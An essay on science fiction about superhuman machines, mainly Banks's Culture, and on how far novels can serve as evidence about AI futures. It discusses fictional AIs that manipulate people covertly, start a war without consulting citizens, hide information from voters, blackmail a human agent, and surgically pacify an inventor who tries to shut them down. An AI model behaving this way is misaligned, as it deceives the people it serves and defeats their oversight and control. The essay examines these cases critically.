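In Egan's Konishi polis, the ban on altering a self-aware citizen without consent is more than custom or law, because it is built into the deepest level of the polis. Egan describes the result as "an inalienable right to madness and suffering". A citizen too damaged to ask for help could suffer for several million million tau, and each million million would feel like more than thirty thousand years.

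The slap-drone and Konishi's rule both rest on a refusal to repair people against their will, but only the slap-drone uses judgement. It has to judge what the murderer it watches is about to do, and it could presumably fetch a doctor if he collapsed, so the people it watches depend on its good sense. Nobody can abuse Konishi's rule or argue their way around it, because it involves no judgement, but for the same reason it allows no exception for someone in agony.

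Advance consent might offer a compromise between them. In Wright's Golden Oecumene, as another LessWrong reader explains, a person can sign a contract that lets others restrain them from destroying themselves. The reader complains that the people who most need such a contract have the wrong temperament to sign one. Advance consent can also be a trap, as it was for AnneMarie in Roger Williams's novel. But it would have spared some of Konishi's mad citizens without compromising anything the founders wanted to protect.

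### A say in common decisions

People in the Culture debate on the information network before they vote. The machine that then carries out the decision is usually a Hub, the AI that runs an Orbital's transport and factories from its centre. Humans serve mainly as liaison officers. One of the few rules the Culture follows with any exactness is that the more someone wants power, the less access to it they should have. Banks adds that the levers of power are spread very widely and are "very short".

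Even without the Minds, one person's vote would count for little, because it decides a ballot only if everybody else splits exactly evenly. If fifty billion people, enough to fill an Orbital, each voted by tossing a coin, that would happen about once in 280,000 ballots, and with any real majority of opinion it would practically never happen. Banks seems to see this, because he says that an individual's influence is greatest in the debate. But a Mind, which also has one vote, could probably hold a separate conversation with every voter on its Orbital, which gives it far more power to persuade than any person has.

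The rule about desire for power is also easier to apply to humans. A committee can rotate its members and pass over the ambitious ones, but nobody rotates a Mind out of its Hub. Most Minds probably satisfy the rule anyway, since they prefer to spend their time in Infinite Fun, the simulated universes they invent. But the rule doesn't protect against Minds that have no wish to govern and act only once, for what they believe is an excellent reason.

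The vote on the Idiran War shows Culture politics at its best. The neutral minority, the Peace faction, lost the vote, but its members didn't have to fight and nobody punished them. Many still refuse to rejoin the main Culture unless it renounces the future use of force.

Banks argues that this is possible because a self-sufficient ship can leave, whereas an army can surround a rebellious town on a planet. A government that destroys the ship also loses whatever the ship would have contributed, and it has to win every time, while the rebels need to win only once. This is a good argument for the independence of ships but a weaker one for the independence of people, because a Culture ship more or less is its Mind, and passengers who disagree with it can move to another ship but can't take their current one with them.

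In *Excession*, a few Minds make a similar decision without a vote. A black sphere that resists every attempt to examine it appears in space, and an informal group of Minds, the Interesting Times Gang, takes charge of the response. The Affront, a cruel and warlike species, seize Culture warships to try to capture the sphere. Fetlińska explains that the Minds manipulated them into this to create an excuse for a war that would end the Affront's cruelty. The Minds think they are morally obliged to do this. They may be right about the Affront, but nobody asked the Culture's citizens, who might have agreed.

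Citizens can't call a vote on something they have never heard of. According to Norman, Special Circumstances, the branch of Contact that handles its dirtiest work, hides the existence of the Empire of Azad from most of the Culture. *The Player of Games* describes total freedom of information in the Culture, except that whatever a Mind holds within itself is as private as the contents of a human brain. The privacy that protects people from ships like *Grey Area* also lets Minds keep secrets from voters. A Mind can hide far more this way than a human official can, and its secrets may include a whole foreign policy.

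By Banks's own standard, this is a serious failing. He writes in his essay that real-world planned economies lacked "continual, intimate and decisive participation" by ordinary citizens in setting their goals. The Culture's citizens take part decisively in the vote on the Idiran war, but not in what happens to the Affront or to Azad.

Rumpala (2012), in *Artificial intelligences and political organization*, treats the Culture as a civilisation built on anarchist principles, in which machines manage most community affairs and free everybody else for "more spiritual or fun activities". He compares it with the various schools of anarchist thought and concludes that the Culture novels raise questions that go beyond them.

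The nineteenth-century anarchist Mikhail Bakunin had no objection to expertise, and said that in the matter of boots he deferred to the bootmaker. But he would consult several experts, compare their advice and make up his own mind. He also thought nobody could be an expert in everything, so each person would lead in some matters and follow in others. The Minds have no laws, police or property with which to force anyone, so an anarchist has little reason to object to them on those grounds. But a Mind is the best bootmaker, doctor, engineer and general, so the humans who follow its advice never get a turn to lead.

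A reader on LessWrong still thinks this is a good bargain. If his life depended on beating Garry Kasparov at chess, he would want the chess program Stockfish to choose the moves, and he doubts that a Culture in which humans made the final decisions could have won the Idiran War. The comparison fits the conduct of the war but not the decision to fight it, because a chess player has already decided to try to win before Stockfish chooses any moves. In the Idiran War, people and machines voted together on whether to fight, and the Minds could then be left to fight well. The Interesting Times Gang took over both the decision to fight and the fighting.

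### Gurgeh and the power to make a difference

Fetlińska describes the humans in *Excession* as intellectually passive and without any impact on the world around them. She links this to the philosopher Andy Clark's idea that evolved creatures avoid storing or processing information in ways that take a lot of effort when their surroundings can do it for them. People use notebooks this way, and in the Culture they use Minds. The humans still plot, but their plots involve practical jokes and unhappy love affairs, while the Minds' plots involve the fate of civilisations. Genar-Hofoen, one of the main human characters, matters to the story largely because a ship called the *Sleeper Service* wants him to make peace with a woman who left him because he was unfaithful.

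Gurgeh brings down an empire by playing a game, but he is less of an exception than he first appears. The drone that helped him cheat blackmails him into going, and Special Circumstances gives him details about Azad a few at a time to keep him interested. Once there, he chooses every move himself and reaches the final against the Emperor. Before the match, Flere-Imsaho tells the Emperor that the Culture will take over if Gurgeh wins, and afterwards it tells Gurgeh that the Culture has used him. On the last page, Banks reveals that Flere-Imsaho was also the blackmailer, which Gurgeh apparently never learns.

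Boris the Brave thinks that Special Circumstances is a sham, since the Minds could build artificial agents more effective than any of its humans. Azad is a partial counterexample. One LessWrong reader suggests that the Minds needed a human "front" to demoralise the empire, and losing to a biological player probably did hurt the Azadians more than losing to a machine would have. So a Mind couldn't simply have replaced Gurgeh. But he thought he was playing a game, and somebody else had decided what the game was for, so he didn't choose the enormous effect he had.

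The Minds don't always choose well either. They disapproved of the Chelgrians' strict caste system and secretly encouraged reform, which set off a civil war that killed billions. Jacobs suspects that the Minds' power is largely "the power of control", which works much better on people who speak their language and use their drugs than on anybody else. If so, the Minds are least reliable in the places where Contact sends them. That might be a reason to involve more people in such decisions, though nothing suggests that a public vote would have predicted the war any better.

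### The main characters argument

Yudkowsky's complaint about the Minds in *Amputation of Destiny* is partly about rank, but it is a stronger argument when we read it as being about agency. Put as premises, it runs roughly like this:

1. People want to shape their own future as well as enjoy it.
2. When far more capable minds share the same playing field, they can do better and faster whatever people might do, so the future depends on them.
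3. People who share a field with such minds therefore can't shape their own future.
4. Nobody needs to create such minds immediately, because a powerful machine that isn't conscious could provide the same health, wealth and safety.
5. Creating a new kind of conscious mind is irreversible, so no small group should do it on everybody's behalf.
6. Superior minds should therefore stay off the field, at least until existing people have grown at their own pace and can decide what sort of minds to add.

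He thinks that making Minds without asking the people already alive would amputate their destiny.

The second premise is about ability, while the fourth relies on the machine not being conscious. An unconscious machine might spare people the feeling of being outranked, but it could still decide everything. If it is strong enough to stop anyone from building a Mind, it has already decided one of the largest questions people could face. A commenter under the post asked whether such a machine would let people found something like the Culture, and which textbooks it would ban.

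Yudkowsky could reply that the machine should enforce a few fixed rules and otherwise not intervene. People don't think of gravity as a ruler, and Konishi's citizens don't seem to think of their polis as one. But Konishi also shows the drawback of fixed rules when something happens that their makers didn't plan for. A guardian that may use its judgement can help in such cases, and the more often it does, the more the future depends on the guardian.

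Another commenter defended the Minds by pointing to the danger from conquerors. That danger is a good reason to want a guardian, but not much of a reason to want one that also composes better symphonies and runs foreign policy. A slap-drone can deal with a murderer without being a Mind, and the Culture diverts most of its would-be emperors into games. The commenter's case is much stronger for enemies like the Idirans, who are harder to deal with.

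The word "pace" creates a problem for the sixth premise, because the people who grew fastest would replace the Minds as the main characters. Yudkowsky answers in the comments that a single guardian could fence off the fast growers or slow the rate at which they experience time. Suppose Ann doubles her abilities in every year she experiences, and Bob takes ten years to double his. If the guardian runs Ann at a tenth of Bob's speed, both will have doubled ten times after a century and be about a thousand times as able as when they started. But Ann will have lived through ten years while Bob lived through a hundred, and Bob will find talking to her very tedious because she responds so slowly.

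Other commenters disliked this plan. One said that everybody would want their own time to run as fast as possible, and that skipping a thousand years means losing a thousand years of being human. Another thought that people would change themselves to keep up, that society would split into groups whose speeds were too different for them to talk to each other, and that those who began with an advantage would keep it. The plan also needs a guardian that decides how fast each person may think, which is much more control than the Minds exercise over anybody.

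Someone else asked Yudkowsky why he should care, since he wouldn't be the main character anyway. Hardly any of us shape the future of our species, and we don't usually feel robbed by those who do. But a world where no human decides is different from one where I don't. If other people are in charge, I can hope to persuade them, replace them or become one of them, and if they go badly wrong, enough of us together can usually stop them. Yudkowsky's argument is most convincing when it is about people collectively, and weaker when he makes it about each person's own story.

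### Two guardians to avoid

In Jack Williamson's story "With Folded Hands" (1947), machines protect people to the point of controlling them. Underhill, who sells household robots in a small town, faces new competition from sleek black machines called humanoids. Their Prime Directive is to serve and obey, and to guard men from harm. They work for nothing once a customer has signed over his property. They stop people from driving or doing anything else that might hurt them, and they fit houses with doors that only humanoids can open. Underhill's daughter gives up the violin because the humanoids play so much better. When their inventor, Sledge, tries to destroy the distant machine that controls them, they operate on his brain, and he wakes up cheerful and harmless. Underhill then tells them that he is perfectly happy, so that they won't operate on him too.

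The humanoids keep their promise, but their directive gives no weight to freedom, so they forbid a walk in the hills over a one-in-a-million chance of a broken neck. They also count unhappiness as a harm, so they treat a person who objects to their care as another problem to fix. Banks's Minds are also protective, but they are prepared to let some people die, and this gives people in the Culture control over their lives. The Minds let Fal lie in pain on her mountain for a day, and they let Linter stay on Earth, where he meets a violent death.

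Aineko, in *Accelerando*, is subtler. The refugees in its care hold elections, raise children and go where they like. If Stross is right that its disguise as a pet is enough to manipulate them, it doesn't need them to sign anything over or pretend to be happy.

People can do as they please and still have lost control. A child in the back seat with a toy steering wheel feels in control for as long as the car happens to turn the right way. If Aineko's interests and the refugees' ever diverge, the refugees will do what suits Aineko and think it was their own idea. Underhill at least knows what the humanoids have taken from him, and if anyone ever found a way to stop them, he would want to use it.

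Gurgeh's treatment lies somewhere between the two. The Culture manipulates him without his knowledge, but the drone later admits at least part of it, just as the Culture admitted its part in the Chelgrian war. A confession doesn't give people back the choices they would otherwise have made, but it lets them get angry, refuse next time or call for a vote. Aineko's refugees can't do any of this about an influence they haven't noticed.

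### What uploading would restore

An uploaded person could have more control over their own life than any biological person has. They could change their own mind and senses, choose how fast their mind runs and keep backups. In a polis like Konishi, nobody else could touch their mind. But this protection depends on the machine running them and on whoever maintains it. One LessWrong reader points out that uploading puts a person's future self at the mercy of whoever holds the data in a thousand years, who could run a billion copies of them in pain. A murderer or tyrant can harm a biological person only until the body dies.

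Uploaded people who think 800 times faster would have far more time to study a question before a ballot, but copying would make fair voting harder. In a polis of a million citizens, somebody who makes a million copies of herself has a majority. If the law gives all her copies a single vote, a million people who may have grown very different from one another have to share it. Banks's rule of one vote for each citizen works partly because Culture people seldom multiply.

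Speed alone wouldn't restore people's power to make a difference if the machines improved just as quickly. Uploaded people would do better to leave. A complete polis is small enough to hold in one hand, so a dissatisfied community could send itself to another star that no superior mind had reached. Banks's argument about rebel ships works much better for them than for the passengers on a Culture ship, since they would take their whole world along and wouldn't need a Mind's permission to steer it. They would have their own playing field, as Yudkowsky wanted, for as long as the faster minds saw no reason to follow, though they would also want to be sure that nobody at home had kept a copy of them.

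## How far a novel can count as evidence

A novelist can simply decide whether faster minds would leave an emigrating polis alone. If Egan had sent pursuers after his citizens, readers would know no more about the real risks of such a journey. Readers can judge these books' arguments about competition, consent and status apart from the stories, because anyone can check the steps. A good novel can also leave readers feeling that they have seen how things would go, and it is less clear how much weight to give that feeling.

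People use novels about the future as forecasts, thought experiments and illustrations. A forecast is a claim about how likely something is, and we check it by waiting. A thought experiment asks what would follow from a set of assumptions, possibly false ones, so we check it by looking for mistakes in the reasoning. An illustration is a vivid example of a claim that has support elsewhere, so it can be invented without weakening the claim. The same book can serve all three purposes. One reader may take *Accelerando* as a prediction that companies will learn to run themselves, another may use it to work out what would happen if they did, and an economist may use it only to illustrate a point.

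### An invented outcome is not an observation

Yudkowsky (2007), in *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*, complains that more than half the time, when he brings up advanced AI, people answer with *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots. They don't believe the films, but they treat them as events on another planet much like Earth, and so as a historical case that might repeat itself. Since the events never happened anywhere, there is no case to learn from.

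Yudkowsky admits that he once argued about a fictional character as if he were real. Somebody claimed that connecting brains to computers wouldn't make people much cleverer, and cited Tunç Blumenthal, a character in Vernor Vinge's novel *Marooned in Realtime*. Yudkowsky protested that Tunç had lost most of his hardware, and only then remembered that Tunç didn't exist. Readers of Banks can easily make the same mistake. Someone who thinks people would tire of living as software might point out that the Culture tried it and went back to bodies, but that happened only because Banks wrote it that way.

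Yudkowsky's deeper objection is that stories can't express uncertainty. In his parody of an adventure story, the hero carries a titanium sword with 30 per cent probability, an iron crowbar with 20 per cent and a black discus with 45 per cent. A real storyteller has to choose one weapon and settle every other detail too, and each choice makes the whole story less likely. If a story depends on fifteen independent details, each 90 per cent likely to be right, the chance that all of them are right is only about one in five. Yet added details often make a story more convincing to readers.

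Yudkowsky also objects to the way stories choose which possibilities we consider. Suppose the future could go in 2¹⁰⁰ equally likely ways. One bit of evidence is enough to rule out half of the possibilities, so 98 bits would cut them to four, and two more would leave one. Nearly all the evidence is needed to narrow the possibilities to a few. People who start by asking whether *The Matrix* will come true, or whether our future will look more like the Culture, *Diaspora* or *Accelerando*, have skipped that step. They consider those last three because they are good books, and overlook futures that would make bad ones. In a passage that Yudkowsky quotes, Bostrom asks when anyone last saw a film in which humankind suddenly goes extinct, without warning and without a successor.

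An author's choices may still count as weak evidence, since some authors think hard about the future. Suppose a reader gives kind superhuman machines a 10 per cent chance of ever existing. If novelists would write about them equally often whether or not they were coming, a novel about them should leave the reader at 10 per cent. Now suppose novelists were slightly better informed, so that 60 per cent would write such a book if the machines were coming and 50 per cent if they weren't. The reader should then move to just under 12 per cent. Asking authors what they expect would be more useful. Banks answered only that kind machines are quite possible.

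### Fiction as thought experiment

Scientists also learn from invented cases, so being invented isn't enough to rule a novel out as evidence. Galileo imagined tying a light stone to a heavy one. If heavier things fall faster, the light stone should slow the heavy one down, but the pair weighs more than the heavy stone alone and so should fall faster. This shows, without an experiment, that the theory contradicts itself. The central puzzle about thought experiments, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thought Experiments*, is how we can learn about reality just by thinking.

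The philosopher Catherine Elgin extends the idea to art. In *Understanding*, Elgin (1993) calls thought experiments scientific fictions, and literary fictions "aesthetic thought experiments". Her argument depends on exemplification, in which a thing shows a property by having it, as a fabric swatch shows its colour. A laboratory experiment exemplifies something by isolating it from the clutter of nature. Elgin later argued that novelists also select and isolate, and contrive situations in which a pattern stands out.

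This describes some of the fiction here rather well. *Friendship Is Optimal* adds one AI to a world otherwise much like ours, so the collapse fairly clearly comes from the AI's drive and its consent rule.

Borstner and Todorović (2025), in *Thought Experiments, Fictions, and Irrelevant Details*, reject the analogy between novels and thought experiments because novels include the irrelevant details that thought experiments leave out. They cite research showing that people judge even bare moral puzzles differently depending on the victims' nationality, or on whether they can identify the victim, and that professional philosophers are also open to such effects. Novels usually identify their victims. Egan introduces readers to Orlando and Liana long before the gamma-ray burst, which very likely affects how readers judge the rescue.

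Calling a story fiction doesn't seem to put readers on guard. In one experiment that Borstner and Todorović describe, two groups read the same story, which contained false statements such as "Mental illness is contagious". The group who thought it was fiction were more likely to agree with the false statements afterwards. Readers apparently check claims presented as fact more carefully than claims in fiction.

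Borstner and Todorović consider extracting a novel's thought experiment and discarding the rest. Their example is Ursula K. Le Guin's *The Matter of Seggri*, about a planet with sixteen women for every man, where women keep men out of colleges, supposedly for the men's own good. A paragraph is enough to make the point about bad excuses for excluding people. But whoever decides which details matter must already have some idea of the lesson, and will tend to find the one they expected.

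The same suspicion applies to anyone who reduces *Accelerando* to a six-step argument about competition for energy, since a reader more interested in families or debt would have extracted something else. Still, written premises are much easier to dispute than a mood. We can see that Banks and Hanson reject different steps only because the steps are written down. Banks denies that clever minds would want endless matter, and Hanson thinks property law might protect what humans need.

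Davies (2024), in *Miščević On Thought Experiments*, argues that some novels are thought experiments in the strict sense. The philosopher Nenad Miščević had excluded novels because he held that a thought experiment should exist mainly to increase knowledge and should have a clear result, whereas critics often praise ambiguity in literature. Davies's counterexample is Graham Greene's *The Third Man*. On some accounts, Greene wrote it to answer E. M. Forster's view that duty to friends outweighs duty to country. That gave him a claim to test, and the story reaches a clear conclusion about it.

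By this standard, few of the books about superior machines qualify. Stross and many of his readers disagree about whether *Accelerando* is hopeful. Iceman's readers split about evenly on whether Equestria is a utopia, though his story looks more clear-cut. *Diaspora* has a fairly clear purpose, since Egan wanted readers to find life as software ordinary, but that sounds more like changing an attitude than testing a claim.

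Even when a novel qualifies, Davies doubts that we learn much from it. He cites Jerome Stolnitz, who argued that a novel gives us a single unreal example, arranged to make the supposed truth look obvious. A good thought experiment has the same weakness, but philosophers vary the story and compare the results. Davies thinks novel readers generally don't do this.

Science fiction readers are a partial exception. Defoloce took Iceman's world and followed a man helping the last holdouts. Yudkowsky's commenters kept proposing new versions of the Culture, and Roger Williams considered waking Caroline up in Cyberspace again. Unlike experimenters, they rarely change one thing at a time, but they notice which changes matter.

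### "Must" and "usually"

Davies points out that philosophers often make claims about how things must be. One possible exception refutes such a claim, even if it never happens. An invented case can therefore be very strong evidence against a claim about how things must be, but almost no evidence against a claim about how they usually are.

Suppose an engineer says that an AI which needs our permission must be safe. Celest-A.I., the AI in Iceman's story, needs permission and gets it from nearly everyone, so the engineer's claim assumes that an AI can't talk people into whatever it wants. The story can expose this assumption without being probable. But if the engineer says only that such an AI would usually be safe, the story is no evidence either way, because it doesn't show how often an AI like Celest-A.I. would occur.

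The exception does have to be possible, though, and a novel doesn't prove that it is. Logicians can show that a set of assumptions is consistent by describing a structure in which all of them are true. A novel is at best a rough sketch of such a structure. Dohrn (2016) warns in *Fiction and Thought Experiment* that a fiction isn't guaranteed to meet even the minimum requirements of logical coherence. There can be contradictions in parts of the story's world that no scene shows, and a busy reader won't look for them. Stross's population figures, for example, are hard to reconcile, but that doesn't stop the story.

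The Culture passes this test reasonably well. Over many books, Banks depicted a society where people can upload freely and choose to die, yet generally prefer to have bodies. His critics complain much more that this is implausible or sad than that it makes no sense. That is a good reason to drop the claim that people with every alternative must give up their biological bodies, but it is very weak evidence of how many would keep them.

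Novels can also teach readers about themselves. Fourteen months after his attack on fictional evidence, Yudkowsky published *Amputation of Destiny*, which discusses the Minds at length. The two are consistent, because he used the Culture to work out what he would dislike about living beside superior machines, and his dislike of a fictional world was still a fact about him.

Such reactions are easy to misread because they depend on how the story is told. Egan could have told the burst from the point of view of the static diplomat, who sees two strangers in borrowed robots arrive with a story that contradicts accepted physics and an offer to turn everybody into software. Some readers who admire the citizens would then probably distrust them. If those readers also stopped preferring uploading, their preference was mostly a liking for Yatima.

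### What a plot needs

The novelist Lois McMaster Bujold told Nautilus that fiction "rewards maximizing drama", and that this makes science fiction useful for brainstorming but not for product development. In these books, the need for drama affects who appears and what happens to them.

Hardly anything goes wrong for a typical Culture citizen. Banks jokes about this in *The Player of Games*, where stories in which things go wrong conventionally begin with somebody losing their terminal. He therefore mostly writes about people who work for Contact or run into it. In his essay, he says that Contact is no more typical of the Culture than an army is of a peaceful state. In *Consider Phlebas*, he writes that no part of the Culture embodied less of its day-to-day character than Special Circumstances.

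Blackmail and secret wars are much more common in the Culture novels than in the society they describe, so Gurgeh's treatment is poor evidence of how the Minds treat everybody else. The plots also need humans whose choices matter, but most Culture humans never get near such a choice. A reader who looks only at the heroes will overestimate both how much the Minds manipulate people and how much people's choices matter.

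*Accelerando* has a different bias. Stross follows one family for three generations, so some of its members have to be around at the end, if only as simulations. The eight billion people affected by the change get one line in a bulletin. Any author who tells the story of a species through a few characters will probably make survival look easier than it would be, even if the story is meant to be bleak.

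Superhuman minds are the hardest problem for using novels as evidence, because human authors have to write them. Stross keeps the Vile Offspring mostly offstage, which is honest but tells us little about them. Banks's Minds are engaging characters, with jokes, grudges and long conversations, but he had to think of every scheme they devise, and a patient reader can follow it. By the end of *Excession*, we know what the Interesting Times Gang was up to. People living beside real minds of that kind might never find out what they had done. The novels therefore probably make such a life look easier to understand than it would be.

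### How AI company leaders use the books

Some people building advanced AI have read these novels closely. *The Digital Tech Broligarchy's Interest in Left-Wing Science Fiction* (Boucher and McAvan, 2026) collects many of their remarks, mostly about Banks. Mark Zuckerberg chose *The Player of Games* for his reading list in 2015. Jeff Bezos called Banks "a huge personal favourite" when Amazon was planning a Culture television series, which it later cancelled.

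Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, wrote on Twitter on 1 April 2018 that the Culture series is brilliant. On DeepMind's own podcast in September 2020, he said it represents how the universe would look once humanity had built AI and was living alongside it. Boucher and McAvan cite the 2018 post and his July 2023 interview on Ezra Klein's *New York Times* podcast for his view of the Culture as "the best picture of a post-AGI future". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people in every area.

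Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX and founded the AI company xAI, called himself a "utopian anarchist of the kind best described by Iain Banks" on Twitter on 17 June 2018. On 14 December 2019 he suggested Banks's *Excession* as a possible favourite but recommended reading *The Player of Games* and *Surface Detail* first. In April 2025 the *New York Times* reported that the company managing his private affairs is called Excession. SpaceX has named the floating platforms on which its rockets land after ships in Banks's Culture novels.

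Musk's remarks are mostly declarations of taste, and a company name proves very little. Boucher and McAvan read a great deal into the name, suggesting that Musk sees himself as the superior intellect of *Excession*, beyond current moralities and manipulating everyone else for a goal only he can see. He may, but people also borrow names from characters they don't want to resemble. Their broader worry is more plausible. Special Circumstances does wrong in order to do good, and a reader who misses Banks's irony could take it as permission to cause a lot of harm now for the sake of abundance later.

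Hassabis comes closer to using the Culture as a forecast, though calling it the best picture of a future doesn't mean he expects that future. His 2020 description also changes Banks's premise, since humanity didn't build the Culture and Banks wondered whether humans could ever build anything similar. Using the novels as a picture of our future therefore means assuming that we could, which Banks left open.

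In October 2024, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, published *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay on what powerful AI could do for health, poverty, peace and work if things go well. According to the e-Discovery Team's *Dario Amodei's Vision*, *The Player of Games* is the only book he mentions in it. Amodei recalls how Gurgeh beats the Emperor at a game designed by a ruthless society, and takes this to show that the Culture's values can win even there. In a passage quoted in the MetaFilter post *GSV Hopelessly Optimistic But Still Right* (2024), he says these values win because they are "the sum of a million small decisions that have clear moral force" and tend to bring people onto the same side.

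Gurgeh's victory isn't evidence, because Banks decided who won. Even within the story, the players differ in more than their values. Gurgeh has drug glands and is the best game player that a far more advanced civilisation could find. But Amodei's argument about small decisions doesn't depend on the novel. People may be more willing to join a side that treats them fairly, and historians could look for cases where this happened and cases where it didn't. Gurgeh's victory is still a good illustration of the claim.

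### Warnings and destinations

Stross thinks technologists should pay much less attention to science fiction writers like him. In November 2023 he gave a talk in Stuttgart called "We're sorry we created the Torment Nexus". The title comes from an internet joke in which a company proudly announces that it has built the Torment Nexus from the classic novel *Don't Create the Torment Nexus*. In the opening, which MetaFilter's *We're sorry we created the Torment Nexus* (2023) reproduces, Stross says that he and other science fiction authors are "terrible guides to the future". In a passage quoted by Willison (2023), he says the rich men who read cyberpunk novels, which are set in grim cities run by corporations, "mistook a dystopia for a road map". That December he repeated the charge in Scientific American's *Tech Billionaires Need to Stop Trying to Make the Science Fiction*.

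The economics writer Noah Smith replied to Stross in Noahpinion's *In defense of science fiction*. He concedes that readers can miss a book's warning. Michael Lewis, for example, wrote *Liar's Poker* as a warning about bond trading, then heard from many fans who wanted to become bond traders. But Smith thinks Stross's *Scientific American* essay drifts from this complaint into a very different one, an objection to the political outlook that billionaires picked up from the classics they grew up on. The two complaints differ since someone could read every warning correctly and still absorb bad politics from the hopeful books.

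The complaint that readers mistake a warning for a road map fits *Accelerando* better than it fits Banks. An entrepreneur who read about the novel's self-running companies and set out to build one would have missed its predatory corporations. Banks meant the Culture as a good place to live, so its admirers haven't made that mistake. Stross's remark that authors are entertainers still applies to those admirers, because Banks had to earn a living too.

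A fair reply to Stross is that people need some idea of what they are aiming for. According to Educating Silicon's *My AI reading list* (2025), most of us are aiming towards or away from things we read as teenagers, and the Culture is by far the most common answer to what a good future with AI looks like. A novel can help with this without being a forecast, just as a couple can learn from an architect's drawing and argue about the kitchen before the house is built.

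A novel's picture of the future is less useful if it is the only one a reader considers. Yudkowsky thinks the worst effect of borrowing other people's imagined futures is that we stop imagining our own, and research on fiction and belief suggests that a vivid world will seem more likely than it should. The Culture also combines features that readers might judge differently if they considered them separately. Educating Silicon openly describes it as a future in which AIs make the big decisions and humanity is in some senses disempowered, but life is still great. Someone who wants the long, healthy lives and the parties should ask whether they also want the Minds, or have accepted them because Banks put them in the same world.

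Banks also never shows how anyone made the Minds kind. They already are when the novels begin, and a company that wanted to build the Culture would have to start by making its machines kind.
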